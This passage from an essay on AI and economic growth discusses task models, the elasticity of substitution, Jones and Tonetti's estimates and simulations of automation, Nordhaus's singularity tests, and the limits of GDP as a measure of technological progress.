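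Fast trends can also stop, as Gordon's example of air travel shows. The Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, and the Boeing 707 cruised at about 600 in 1958. If speeds had kept growing at that rate, airliners would fly at about 24,000 miles an hour in 2026, faster than a satellite in low orbit. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but few travellers would pay for the extra speed.

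Kurzweil answers that when one technology reaches its limits, another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. This has been true of computing for a long time. It was also true of aircraft when jets replaced propellers, but airlines then found no successor to jets that they could run at a profit.

### Machines that replace their users

Defenders of Kurzweil have a good reply to the economic record since 2001. An accounting firm that buys faster computers still needs accountants to use them, but a machine that could do an accountant's whole job would add to the supply of labour, and so could restart the loop behind the earlier acceleration. Decades of cheaper computing without faster growth would be weak evidence against this, because those computers could not replace most of their users.

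The distinction is sound, but it makes the long trend in computing much less relevant. The important question is whether machines can do most of the work that people do, and the smooth rise in computing per dollar doesn't show when that will happen. AI's performance on real jobs is better evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the group tested six recent models on tasks from its own work in November 2026. None met the standard it expects of employees, including the two that lead its capability index.

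Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, doubts that even much more capable AI would stand out in the growth figures. According to FAI, he sees AI and the technologies that led to it as a main source of the existing productivity trend, not an addition to it. This is close to Jones's idea that each great invention only keeps growth from falling. But Karpathy also finds the logic of self-improving machines compelling, and that logic implies that growth would depart from the trend.

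Until the middle of the twentieth century, "computer" was a job title for people who did calculations by hand. Electronic machines took over all of their work, but economic growth did not accelerate permanently, because these workers were a tiny part of the labour force and the machines could do little else. AI would have to replace people across a far wider range of work to have a different effect. The rise in time horizons from hours to a week shows rapid progress on longer tasks, mostly in software, but it is much weaker evidence that AI can do such a wide range of work.

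## Does greater capability turn into output?

Most production combines many tasks, so once machines become very good at some of them, output depends mainly on the others, which become bottlenecks. Computers can invert matrices quickly, for example, but Jones points out that people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Economists study this problem with task models, which treat the economy as a list of tasks that people or machines can do. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI developers to the weight economists give to these bottlenecks.

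### How easily one task makes up for another

The most important number in a task model is the elasticity of substitution, also written σ, though it has nothing to do with the σ in Jones's formula for long-run growth. It measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. For two equally important tasks, X₁ and X₂, the standard formula for output is:

Y = (½ × X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × X₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

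Suppose a firm designs and builds houses. It does 1 unit of each task, so its output is 1. Software then multiplies the design work the firm can do, while construction stays the same.

| σ | Output with 10 times the design work | With 1,000 times | With unlimited design work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 31.6 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | 266 | no limit |

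When σ is below 1, both tasks are essential and output has a ceiling. With σ at 0.3, the firm gets nearly all the possible benefit from the first tenfold improvement, and a further hundredfold improvement adds almost nothing. These essential tasks are the economy's weak links. Kremer's "O-ring" theory of production is named after an extreme case, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

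### Baumol's cost disease

The elasticity also determines how the firm's costs are divided. Suppose design accounts for 50% of costs and the amount of design work increases tenfold. If σ is 0.5, the price of design falls so much that its share of costs drops to 9%. If σ is 2, the increase in design work outweighs the fall in its price, and the share rises to 76%.

The economist William Baumol described the first pattern, known as Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s. The shift to services that Vollrath blames for part of the American slowdown is an example. As farming and manufacturing became far more productive, their share of the economy shrank.

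In a 2019 chapter, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's idea to automation. They started from a problem in an earlier model by Joseph Zeira, in which σ is 1 and income per worker grows at the rate of technological growth divided by labour's share of income. If technology improves by 1% a year, income per worker grows by 1.5% when machines do a third of the work and by 3% when they do two-thirds. Two centuries of automation should therefore have kept raising the growth rate, but American growth stayed near 2%.

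When σ is below 1, automation raises capital's share of income because machines do more of the tasks, but it also lowers that share because the goods they make become cheaper. Aghion and his co-authors show that if firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth can settle at a constant rate with capital's share near one-third, even as the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero. In that case, workers still earn about two-thirds of income because the few tasks they do are essential and expensive.

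The long-run growth rate in this case is the fraction of remaining tasks automated each year divided by 1 − σ. If σ is 0.5 and firms automate 1% of the remaining tasks each year, income per person grows by 2% a year. At that pace, firms would automate half the tasks in about 70 years and nine-tenths in about 230, and the growth rate would stay the same throughout.

This explains how steady growth and constant automation can go together, but it doesn't show that they will. If firms automated 3% of the remaining tasks a year, growth would be 6%. Aghion and his co-authors admit that economists know too little to predict the pace of automation. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggest another explanation of the record, that people may have invented new tasks as fast as machines took over old ones.

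### Measuring automation since 1950

To find out how fast automation has actually gone, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fitted a task model to American data. The output of each task is:

(machine productivity at the task × machines used) + (human productivity at the task × labour used)

Machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper. Total output combines all the tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1. A separate multiplier covers everything else that affects productivity, such as better products or a worse allocation of resources.

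Their main value for σ is 0.3, based on research into how easily firms substitute capital for labour. One review of many studies estimates this elasticity of substitution at about 0.3, and other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. These numbers include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower.

In this model, the switch to a machine does not raise productivity when it happens. A firm makes the change at the point where a machine costs the same as a worker, so at first it saves nothing. The gain comes later because machines improve faster than people do. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) therefore has two parts:

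TFP growth = growth common to all tasks + capital's share of income × (growth of machine productivity − growth of human productivity)

To separate the two parts, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks. No statistical agency records this, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. For each sector, the tool listed at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do, then estimated how much of each task machines did in various years. The average estimate for private business was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. These figures imply that firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

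Output per unit of labour, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year between 1950 and 2023. Automation at 1.7% a year contributed 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 2.4 percentage points, leaving about −0.1 for the growth common to all tasks. Nearly all of the actual TFP growth of 1.2% a year therefore came from machines, whose productivity must have grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people.

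The calculation also relies on the assumption that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as complex mathematics, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

### An economy that stopped automating in 1950

Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over another task. The economy would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth. Machines would have become so good at their 1950 tasks that those tasks cost almost nothing. Capital's share of income would have fallen from 35% in 1950 to nearly zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42%. After that, further improvements would have added little to output. The finding supports the weak-link view of computing, which holds that growth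 comes from giving machines new tasks, because improving them at their existing tasks soon adds little to output.

The losses are smaller for individual industries, partly because Jones and Tonetti assume the halt came in 1987 for most of them. They range from 20% of TFP growth in computer manufacturing to 57% in car making, with retail and software at 50%.

The 87% figure is sensitive to its assumptions, however. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5. A figure above 100% means that productivity would have fallen without further automation. The result also depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of how much of each task machines did. If firms automated tasks at half the rate ChatGPT reported, the machines' advantage drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the growth common to all tasks could be as high as 1.1%. Automation would then explain almost none of the historical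 growth in productivity. A language model's estimate of how much of a task machines did in 1957 is weak evidence for such a large claim, and Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic".

They label the paper preliminary, and its numbers have changed. Their January 2026 slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, used a σ of 0.5 and gave a loss of 134%. The March version uses a σ of 0.3 and gives a loss of 87%. By July they were apparently using 0.2, the value discussed in Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical response to a talk by Jones. Based on the March paper's tests, a σ of 0.2 would put the loss between 57% and 87%.

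### What unlimited capability would be worth

The same model gives a simple formula for the extreme case in which AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that now make up a share s of GDP, while nothing else changes.

1. Sort all tasks into two groups, the ones AI will transform and the rest. Y^((σ−1)/σ) is then the sum of one term for each group.
2. In competitive markets, each term's share of that sum equals the group's share of GDP. The tasks AI will transform account for s, and the rest for 1 − s.
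3. Since σ is below 1, the exponent is negative. As the output of the transformed tasks goes to infinity, their term goes to zero.
4. The sum shrinks to 1 − s of its old value. Raising it to the power σ/(σ−1) to get back to Y shows that output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | Half of all paid work (33% of GDP) | Half of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
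| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.38 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 38 | 512 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Free and perfect software would make the economy about 2% richer if σ is 0.5, and less than 1% richer if σ is 0.3. The middle column is a rough guess at cognitive work's share of GDP. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose half of that pays for work people could do remotely on a computer. Infinite productivity in all of this work would raise GDP by only 19% if σ is 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti give 18%). Conversable Economist reports a similar example from Jones's essay, in which AI replaces cognitive labour that makes up half of all inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. That matches the last column when σ is 0.2.

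These are one-off gains in the level of output. A 19% gain spread over ten years would add about 1.75 percentage points a year to growth, almost doubling the American rate, but only for those ten years.

The formula probably understates the gain, because it leaves out what the replaced workers would produce in other jobs. If AI did all cognitive work, a third of the economy's inputs would be free for other tasks. If the replaced workers were as good at building, nursing and teaching as the people already doing those jobs, the output of the remaining tasks would rise by half. Total output would then be multiplied by 1.19 × 1.5, a rise of about 78%. In practice the transfer would be slow and imperfect, so 19% and 78% are better seen as the ends of a range.

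The table also shows that the gain in output depends heavily on σ. For cognitive work, output rises by a fifth when σ is 0.3 and more than triples when it is 0.75. As σ approaches 1, the formula's ceiling on output rises without limit. Few estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour reach 0.75, but all the estimates come from economies where machines could do only some of the work.

### Two simulations of the future

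A one-off calculation leaves out AI's effects on research and on the automation of further tasks. Jones and Tonetti include both in their simulations. New ideas make machines more productive, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research, a loop that Jones and Tonetti call a flywheel. They assume that society spends a fixed share of output on research and that new ideas become harder to find at the rate Jones estimated for the American economy.

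The two simulations differ in how quickly machines improve. One uses the record of all private business since 1950. The other supposes that AI makes machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. These are the results in the March version:

| | As in private business | As in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in productivity growth, points a year | 3.6 | 9.5 |
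| Growth in income per person at the start, % a year | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | almost 10% by 2040 |
| Strength of the loop (Φ) | 0.95 | 2.06 |

In the first simulation, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people.

The difference depends on the strength of the loop, Φ (phi), which is the percentage by which output eventually rises again after each initial rise of 1%, once the extra income has paid for research and machines. If Φ is below 1, each round of growth is smaller than the last, and income per person eventually grows at Φ × n ÷ (1 − Φ), where n is population growth. With Φ at 0.95 and n at 1%, that is 19% a year, though the economy takes centuries to approach that rate. If Φ is above 1, each round is larger than the last and growth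 keeps accelerating.

So the "business as usual" simulation is just below the threshold between very fast growth and an explosion, and small changes can push it over. In the January slides, with σ at 0.5, Φ was 1.4 and income reached infinity, though only after about 178 years. Even the slow simulation therefore suggests only that the first several decades would look almost normal, not that growth would stay at 2% permanently.

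Both simulations also depend on whether machines eventually do every task. Jones and Tonetti try three paths: machines take over every task, people keep 3% of tasks for ever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without disappearing. In the first simulation, the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines do everything, and falls to 0.5% a year if people keep some of the tasks. Jones and Tonetti chose that 0.5%, the rate at which people get better at their own tasks, by "introspection".

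The fast simulation shows what would happen if AI broke with past trends, but it is not evidence that AI will. It starts with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the rate recorded in the United States. Growth is even faster in later versions. Jones's May version includes 13% growth, which Bayesian Investor dates to 2040.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) looked for signs of a "singularity", a point beyond which rapid progress in computing makes economic growth rise sharply. Here too, the effect on growth depends on substitution. If firms can easily replace other inputs with information, growth can rise without limit. If substitution is hard for both firms and consumers, further progress in computing eventually stops affecting growth. If consumers can substitute easily but firms can't, growth rises only to the rate at which the information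 industries improve.

He first looked at consumers, using data on American spending in 89 categories from 1929 to 2012. Categories whose relative prices fell tended to take a smaller share of spending, which means consumers did not substitute easily and Baumol's cost disease prevailed.

For producers, Nordhaus simulated an economy in which σ is 1.25 and technology makes capital 10% more productive every year. Capital's share of income slowly rises and growth accelerates, although the pace of innovation never changes. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post by Hanson on Overcoming Bias, says that Nordhaus drew six predictions from the model about which way economic data should move, and that the data moved the opposite way on four. For instance, productivity growth was slowing when the model predicted it would rise. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary of the study, reports that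 he concluded there would be no singularity before 2100.

Some of the indicators look different now. American productivity growth has picked up since 2019, and labour's share of income in nonfarm business is at a record low, which leaves about 47% for capital. But a singularity would push capital's share towards 100%, and that share was already rising before generative AI, from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023 on Jones and Tonetti's figures. The tests could detect an acceleration already under way, but they cannot rule out one that starts when machines gain a new ability.

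Computing provides a more direct test. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its owners should have earned a growing share of GDP as it became cheaper. Jones and Tonetti find that this share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, while the number of transistors on a chip kept multiplying. Falling prices outweighed the growth in use, as they would with σ below 1. The data come from a 2024 release, so they exclude most of the recent spending on AI data centres. They also cover computers that could do only certain tasks, and a machine that takes over many new tasks could raise the share again even if σ stays low.

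### Aiming invention at the bottlenecks

Weak links are also the most profitable things to fix, so inventors and investors have good reason to work on them. In the example of the house builder with σ at 0.5, a 10% improvement in construction raises output by about 5% at first. After design work has increased tenfold, construction makes up 91% of costs and the same improvement raises output by 9%.

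Jones and Tonetti allow for only part of this. In their simulations, rising wages lead firms to automate more tasks, but each new idea improves machines at every task by the same proportion. Automation could be faster than the simulations suggest, because real researchers can concentrate on the task that most limits output.

But inventors have had this incentive all along, and by Jones and Tonetti's measure firms still automated only about 2% of the remaining tasks a year. The rate has slowed slightly since 2000. The argument changes the forecast only if AI makes researchers much better at removing bottlenecks than they have been. That depends on how much of their work machines can take over.

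### Substitution over longer periods

Over decades, people can also change how they make things. A farm in 1900 could not replace its ploughmen by buying more of anything else, but farms now use satellite-guided tractors. If substitution gets easier when firms have time to redesign their work, a low σ estimated from short-run data could make long-run forecasts too pessimistic.

The model already includes part of this, because Jones and Tonetti treat the ox, the plough and the guided tractor as successive ways of doing one task, tilling the soil. Firms can completely replace people within a task, but σ limits how far plenty of tilling can make up for a lack of harvesting, and time seems less likely to change that. The long American record also supports a low value of σ, because computing has had half a century to spread through the economy and its share of income is still small.

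Customers could instead do without a task. Jones and Tonetti list jobs that may need people for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor replies that a growing automated industry would not need some of these, such as dementia care. That may be true of the industry's physical output, but whether GDP would grow as fast depends on how much people keep spending on care and teaching.

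### If no essential human task remains

Bayesian Investor mainly objects that σ stops mattering for the forecast once people are no longer the weak link. The post predicts general-purpose robots as capable as a typical worker by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. According to the post, Jones's slow simulation has such robots arriving in the 2040s or later, and this difference in timing explains nearly all of the disagreement.

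If machines can do every task, including building more machines, the growth rate follows in three steps:

1. Extra workers are no longer needed to operate extra machines, so doubling the machines doubles output. Y = B × K, where K is the stock of machines and B is what each unit of machinery produces in a year.
2. The economy reinvests a share v of its output in new machines, and a fraction d of the old ones wears out. The stock therefore grows at v × B − d a year.
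3. If B is constant, output grows at the same rate: growth = v × B − d.

Today investment alone can't sustain growth, because each extra machine needs someone to run it and B falls as machines outnumber workers. Full automation removes that limit. Output then grows as fast as machines can build more machines, which depends on B and v. Jones and Tonetti assume that 20% of output is reinvested and 5% of capital wears out each year. They also assume a capital stock worth 2.5 years of output, which makes B about 0.4.

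| Yearly output per unit of machinery (B) | Share of output reinvested (v) | Growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 3 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 15 |
| 1.0 | 20% | 15 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 45 |

Full automation would produce explosive growth only if machines quickly produced output worth as much as they cost, or if their owners reinvested a much larger share of that output. If a fully automated economy got as much output from each unit of machinery as today's economy gets with the help of workers, and reinvested the same share of it, it would grow by only 3% a year.

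Better technology would supply the first of these over time. When B is rising, its growth rate is added to the formula. If B starts at 0.4 and rises by 4% a year, roughly the pace at which Jones and Tonetti think machines have improved, output grows by 7% a year at first, 15% after about 18 years and 31% after 35. If research sped up as output grew, growth would reach these rates sooner.

The last few tasks that still need people limit how much output can rise. If machines become infinitely productive at work that makes up 95% of GDP, the earlier formula with σ at 0.3 multiplies output by 20^0.43, or 3.6. If all the people and equipment this frees could move into the remaining 5%, output would rise about 72-fold. After either increase, growth would slow to the rate at which people improve at the work they still do.

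Bayesian Investor's forecast is more open to doubt than the derivation. Its evidence for capable robots by 2030 is mainly METR's time horizons, which mostly measure performance on software tasks, and the claim that the same trend will hold for physical work. The post makes a stronger point about Jones and Tonetti's historical data, which end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. Even Bayesian Investor expects energy to replace labour as the weak link after 2030. Scarce energy would restore the brake on growth, because B would fall as the number of machines rose.

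### Observations that would favour each side

Growth over the next few years can help distinguish between the two simulations. In the March version, growth in income per person should exceed 6% a year by 2030 if machines everywhere improve as they have in computing, but stay close to 2% if they improve as they have in private business. Growth over those years cannot show whether some tasks will always need people, because in the slow simulation the paths to different outcomes look alike for most of a century.

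Wages in partly automated jobs would be better evidence of whether weak links still limit output. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones notes that there are now more of them and that they earn more. Reading scans is one part of the job, and automating it made the other parts more valuable. If pay keeps rising for electricians, nurses and others whose work is only partly automated, weak links are still limiting output. If pay falls in one such occupation after another while output grows quickly, machines are taking over whole jobs, as Jones expects self-driving cars to do with Uber drivers' jobs.

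Another useful measure is the share of GDP that goes to the owners of computers. If it keeps falling despite heavy use of AI, that would support Jones and Tonetti's view that cheap capability soon stops adding much. A sustained rise while the price of computing keeps falling would mean either that computers were taking over new tasks fast enough to outweigh the fall in price, or that substitution is easier than the estimates imply.

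People could count automated tasks directly from company records, which could replace ChatGPT's estimates. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, historically, about 2% of the remaining tasks were automated each year in the whole economy and 4% in the computer industry. A rise towards 4% across many industries would support the fast simulation, especially if it included physical work. For full automation, the key measure is how long a factory run by robots takes to produce new robots and factories worth as much as itself, with everything from mining to repairs included.

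## Would GDP show a technological acceleration?

Most forecasts of AI's economic effects are forecasts of real GDP, so they describe technological progress only as well as GDP does. Economists have two complaints about GDP. One is that statisticians measure some things badly, especially new goods, free goods and improvements in quality, which is a problem better data could fix. The other is about how GDP combines many goods into one number, which would remain a problem even with perfect data.

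### How statisticians add up different goods

Nobody can add loaves of bread to haircuts, so statisticians weight each good by its share of total spending. The growth of real consumption, the largest part of GDP, is:

growth = (good 1's share of spending × growth in its quantity) + (good 2's share × growth in its quantity) + …

Suppose households spend 90% of their money on food and 10% on phone calls. If they get 1% more food and 20% more calls, real consumption grows by 0.9% + 2%, or 2.9%. Statisticians keep updating the shares, so a good counts for less as its share of spending falls.

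Statisticians usually estimate quantities by dividing spending by a price index, rather than counting them directly. If spending on lamps rises 5% and the price index for lamps rises 3%, the measured quantity rises by about 2%. Any error in the price index therefore becomes an error in measured growth.

### The price of light

Nordhaus tested price indexes using light, which people have always wanted. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* recounts that he burned 9 kg of wood, then sesame oil in a Roman lamp, and measured the light from each with a meter. He calculated how much light people in different periods could get for 60 hours of work.

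| Source of light | 60 hours of work bought as much light as a modern bulb gives in |
|---|---|
| Wood fire | 54 minutes |
| Tallow candles, 18th century | about 10 hours |
| Carbon-filament bulb, 1900 | 10 days |
| Tungsten bulb, 1920 | more than 5 months |
| Ordinary bulb, 1990 | 10 years |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, early 1990s | 52 years |

The price of light fell by a factor of about 500,000 from the wood fire to the fluorescent bulb. Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, compared this price with a traditional price index and found that the index had overstated price growth since about 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600, or roughly 3.5% to 4% a year.

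Much of the error can arise when people switch from one technology to another. Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* cites figures from Nordhaus showing that an early gas lamp gave 0.25 lumens per watt and an electric bulb in 1883 gave 2.6. A statistician who tracked the price of gas until households switched, and the price of electricity afterwards, would have missed that tenfold gain.

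Yet correcting the price of light would hardly change GDP. If households spend 1% of their money on light, overstating its inflation by 4 percentage points a year lowers measured growth by only 0.04 points. The example would matter more if other goods had improved in the same way, but many have not. A nail from the 1700s, for example, is still recognisable today. Sichel, in *The Price of Nails since 1700*, finds that the price of nails has fallen about 15-fold from its peak relative to other consumer prices.

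### Errors in both directions

A study of Sears catalogues covers a much wider range of goods. Marginal Revolution's *Cataloging Growth* (2026) reports its finding that American consumption of goods grew 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, compared with 10.3-fold using standard price indexes. That raises growth from 2.6% to 4.2% a year. The researchers used language models to extract the features of 5.1 million products, then estimated how much each feature added to the price. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) describes one of their examples, in which $5.98 bought a plaid gingham dress in 1922 and an ornate all-silk one six years later.

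The correction is especially large for the years before the Second World War. If it is right, early growth was faster than the official record shows, and the later slowdown in goods was larger.

Other recent work finds that statisticians have understated inflation, and so overstated growth. Lyons, Shertzer and Gray (2026), in *Rental Prices and the Cost of Living in the United States, 1914–2006*, rebuilt the record of rents, which raised estimated average inflation over those years from 3.3% to 3.6%. Argente, Hsieh and Lee (2026), in *Inferring Prices from Quantities*, estimate that inflation from 1959 to 2019 was 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points a year higher than in an index built from official prices. They suggest that adjusting only for better quality can make measured inflation too low.

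Large corrections also can't extend very far back, because they imply impossibly low consumption a few centuries ago, as Gordon points out in *Apparel Prices 1914-93 and the Hulten/Brueghel Paradox*. Suppose true growth had been 1.5 percentage points a year faster than recorded for 400 years. A family that historians think lived on the equivalent of $2,000 a year at the start of that period would have had about $5, too little to survive. The bias must have been much smaller, or even negative, for some of that time.

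### Did missing digital goods cause the slowdown after 2004?

Some economists thought productivity growth only seemed to slow after 2004 because statistics left out smartphones, free apps and social networks. That would be true only if the error grew after 2004. If statisticians missed half a percentage point of growth a year both before and after 2004, true growth was higher than reported in both periods but slowed just as much.

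Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculated that American GDP in 2015 would have been $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person, without the slowdown. He then looked in four places for signs that this much output had gone unmeasured.

- **Other countries.** Productivity growth fell in 29 of 30 countries, and the size of the fall was unrelated to how many households had broadband or how large the technology industries were.
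- **The value of the internet to its users.** Most estimates of what users gain beyond what they pay came to between $17 billion and $132 billion a year. The largest, which values the time people spend online, was $842 billion, less than a third of the gap.
- **Technology industries.** Their real value added grew 64% between 2004 and 2015. To fill the gap, it would have had to grow almost fivefold.
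- **Incomes.** If companies paid workers to make products and then gave them away, national income would exceed measured output. It did, but the difference appeared in 1998, during the productivity boom, and came from high profits rather than wages.

None of these tests is decisive alone, as Syverson says, but they all support the same conclusion. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) even found, in *Does the United States have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem*, that correcting the prices of computer hardware makes the slowdown in labour productivity larger. The US produced more of that hardware before 2004, so errors in its price had a larger effect then.

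Later research on free goods gives somewhat more support to those who doubt the slowdown. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *GDP-B*, propose a measure that adds the benefits of new and free goods to GDP. They ask people how much money they would accept to give up a service such as Facebook. According to Brynjolfsson (2025), participants risk losing access, which gives them a reason to answer honestly. Facebook adds 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to welfare growth, and better smartphones add about 0.63.

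Together these come to about 0.7 points, nearly half of the 1.5-point fall in productivity growth that Syverson studied. But they can't simply be subtracted from that fall, because statisticians also missed benefits from earlier inventions. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) cites the economist Jerry Hausman's 1999 finding that the official price index for telecommunications had risen 2.3 points a year too fast because it left out mobile phones. Only a GDP-B series that also covered the boom years could show whether the missing benefits had grown.

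The gains to users are large in any case. NBER's *Estimating Consumer Welfare Gains from Free Online Services* reports that Facebook is worth $284 billion to its users in 13 countries. Its owner, Meta, earned $115 billion from worldwide advertising on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp combined.

### AI in the national accounts

AI could become the next large source of error in GDP. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American spending on AI computing rose by about 144% a year in 2024 and 2025, while the price of AI at a fixed level of performance fell by 94% a year. Quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year.

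Little of this appears in GDP. Falling prices offset most of the growth in quantity, and businesses buy much of the output to make other products, so GDP counts it only within the value of the final product. At most, if all the quality gains had passed into final goods, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 percentage points higher in 2025.

The true figure is probably far lower, because the estimate treats benchmark scores as economic value. Korinek and McKelvey think the error could become large enough to matter for the headline figures, though they do not claim that it is yet. Their reason is that earlier digital technology still needed people to use it, while AI may replace those people.

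### Food and string quartets

In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), Philip Trammell, a researcher at Epoch AI, argues that real GDP could fall as a result of changes that leave people better off, even if statisticians recorded every price, quality and free service correctly. His example starts with an economy that produces only food. Food output grows 5% a year, so GDP does too. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows 1% a year. GDP growth is now an average of 5% and 1%, and it keeps falling as people spend a larger share of their money on music.

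This happens because people can have enough of a good. In a simple version, each good gives satisfaction equal to its quantity ÷ (1 + its quantity), so no amount of food can give more than 1. People's spending on each good is then proportional to quantity ÷ (1 + quantity)². If people have 4 units of food and 1 of music when quartets arrive, the economy develops as follows.

| Years since quartets arrived | Units of food | Units of music | Food's share of spending | GDP growth, % a year | Satisfaction | Satisfaction if nobody had invented quartets |
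|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.0 | 39% | 2.6 | 1.30 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 14 | 1.3 | 21% | 1.8 | 1.49 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 46 | 1.6 | 8% | 1.3 | 1.60 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 526 | 2.7 | 1% | 1.0 | 1.73 | 1.00 |

People in the economy with quartets have just as much food and also have music, so they are better off in every year. But their GDP rises only 4.4-fold in the century after quartets arrive, while GDP in the economy without music rises more than 130-fold. A perfect version of GDP-B would also count the benefit of the invention itself, which in this example multiplies GDP by about five, but the total rise would still be only about 23-fold.

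If the musicians then stopped playing, both economies would have the same food and nothing else. The one that once had music would still have the lower GDP, because losing the quartets can only reduce it further. Real GDP therefore depends on the order of events as well as on what people end up with.

### Why GDP still works for comparing countries

Countries with higher GDP per person are nearly always better places to live. In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2010) combined consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality into one index of welfare and found that it was highly correlated with GDP per person. The two measures differed notably in some places, such as Western Europe, where living standards were closer to America's than GDP suggests.

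Trammell accepts this correlation but thinks it is a poor guide to possible futures. At any one time, all countries can choose from much the same goods, and a country with a higher GDP can afford more of them. Within one country, GDP and living standards both rise over the decades as technology improves. But the goods available may differ between two possible futures.

In Trammell's example, the quantity of the first good grows 5% a year, the second 2.5%, the third 1.67% and so on. An economy with n goods eventually grows 5 ÷ n percent a year, which is 2.5% with two goods and 1% with five, although people with five goods are better off. GDP and prosperity would still move together across countries or decades within any one of these futures.

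New goods can improve quickly. Semiconductors, for example, have improved much faster than musical performances. But Trammell gives two reasons why greater variety might hold growth down. Researchers have to divide their effort among more products, and producers of a new good make only small quantities at first, so they take longer to learn how to make it cheaply. The strength of these effects is an empirical question that his examples do not settle.

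### A model in which every good explodes

In Trammell's most extreme model, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, but at different times. He compares this to books. Anyone can now download the *Canterbury Tales* for free, so readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

In the model, one unit of spending buys 1/t units of a good, where t is the number of periods left until the good becomes free. It buys 1 unit when one period remains, 10 when a tenth of a period remains, and an infinite amount when the good becomes free. People buy only goods within one period of becoming free, because the others are still too expensive.

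| Periods until the good is free | Quantity bought | Spending, relative to the average good people buy | Growth in quantity, % a period | Spending × growth, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 1,055 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 289 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.92 | 434 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.18 | 2,171 | 400 |

As a good approaches abundance, its quantity grows faster, but people spend less on it. The two effects cancel exactly, so every good contributes the same amount to GDP growth, which is always 400% a period. A period can be any length. If a good takes 200 years to go from its first sale to being free, GDP grows 2% a year.

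*Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2023) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which a constant number of new goods each year produces steady GDP growth without an exponential rise in quantity, quality or variety. Trammell tentatively suggests that such a process helps explain why growth in the leading economies has been so steady. If so, the 2% trend is weaker evidence about technology than it appears, because progress in individual technologies could have sped up enormously without changing it.

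In the model, well-being rises steadily, because in each period people get as much as they could want of a fixed number of additional goods. The quantities produced grow explosively, though nobody needs most of the extra output, and GDP doesn't show this explosion.

A general speeding-up would also show in GDP. If goods took 20 years to become free instead of 200, GDP in the model would grow 20% a year instead of 2%. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect a similar speed-up from AI, with a century of technological progress in less than a decade. If the speed-up were uniform, GDP growth could stay low only if AI also changed what people spend money on, for example by creating many more new goods that remain scarce. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect uneven progress, however, with mathematics and computing speeding up more than fields that need slow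 experiments.

### How much depends on people's tastes

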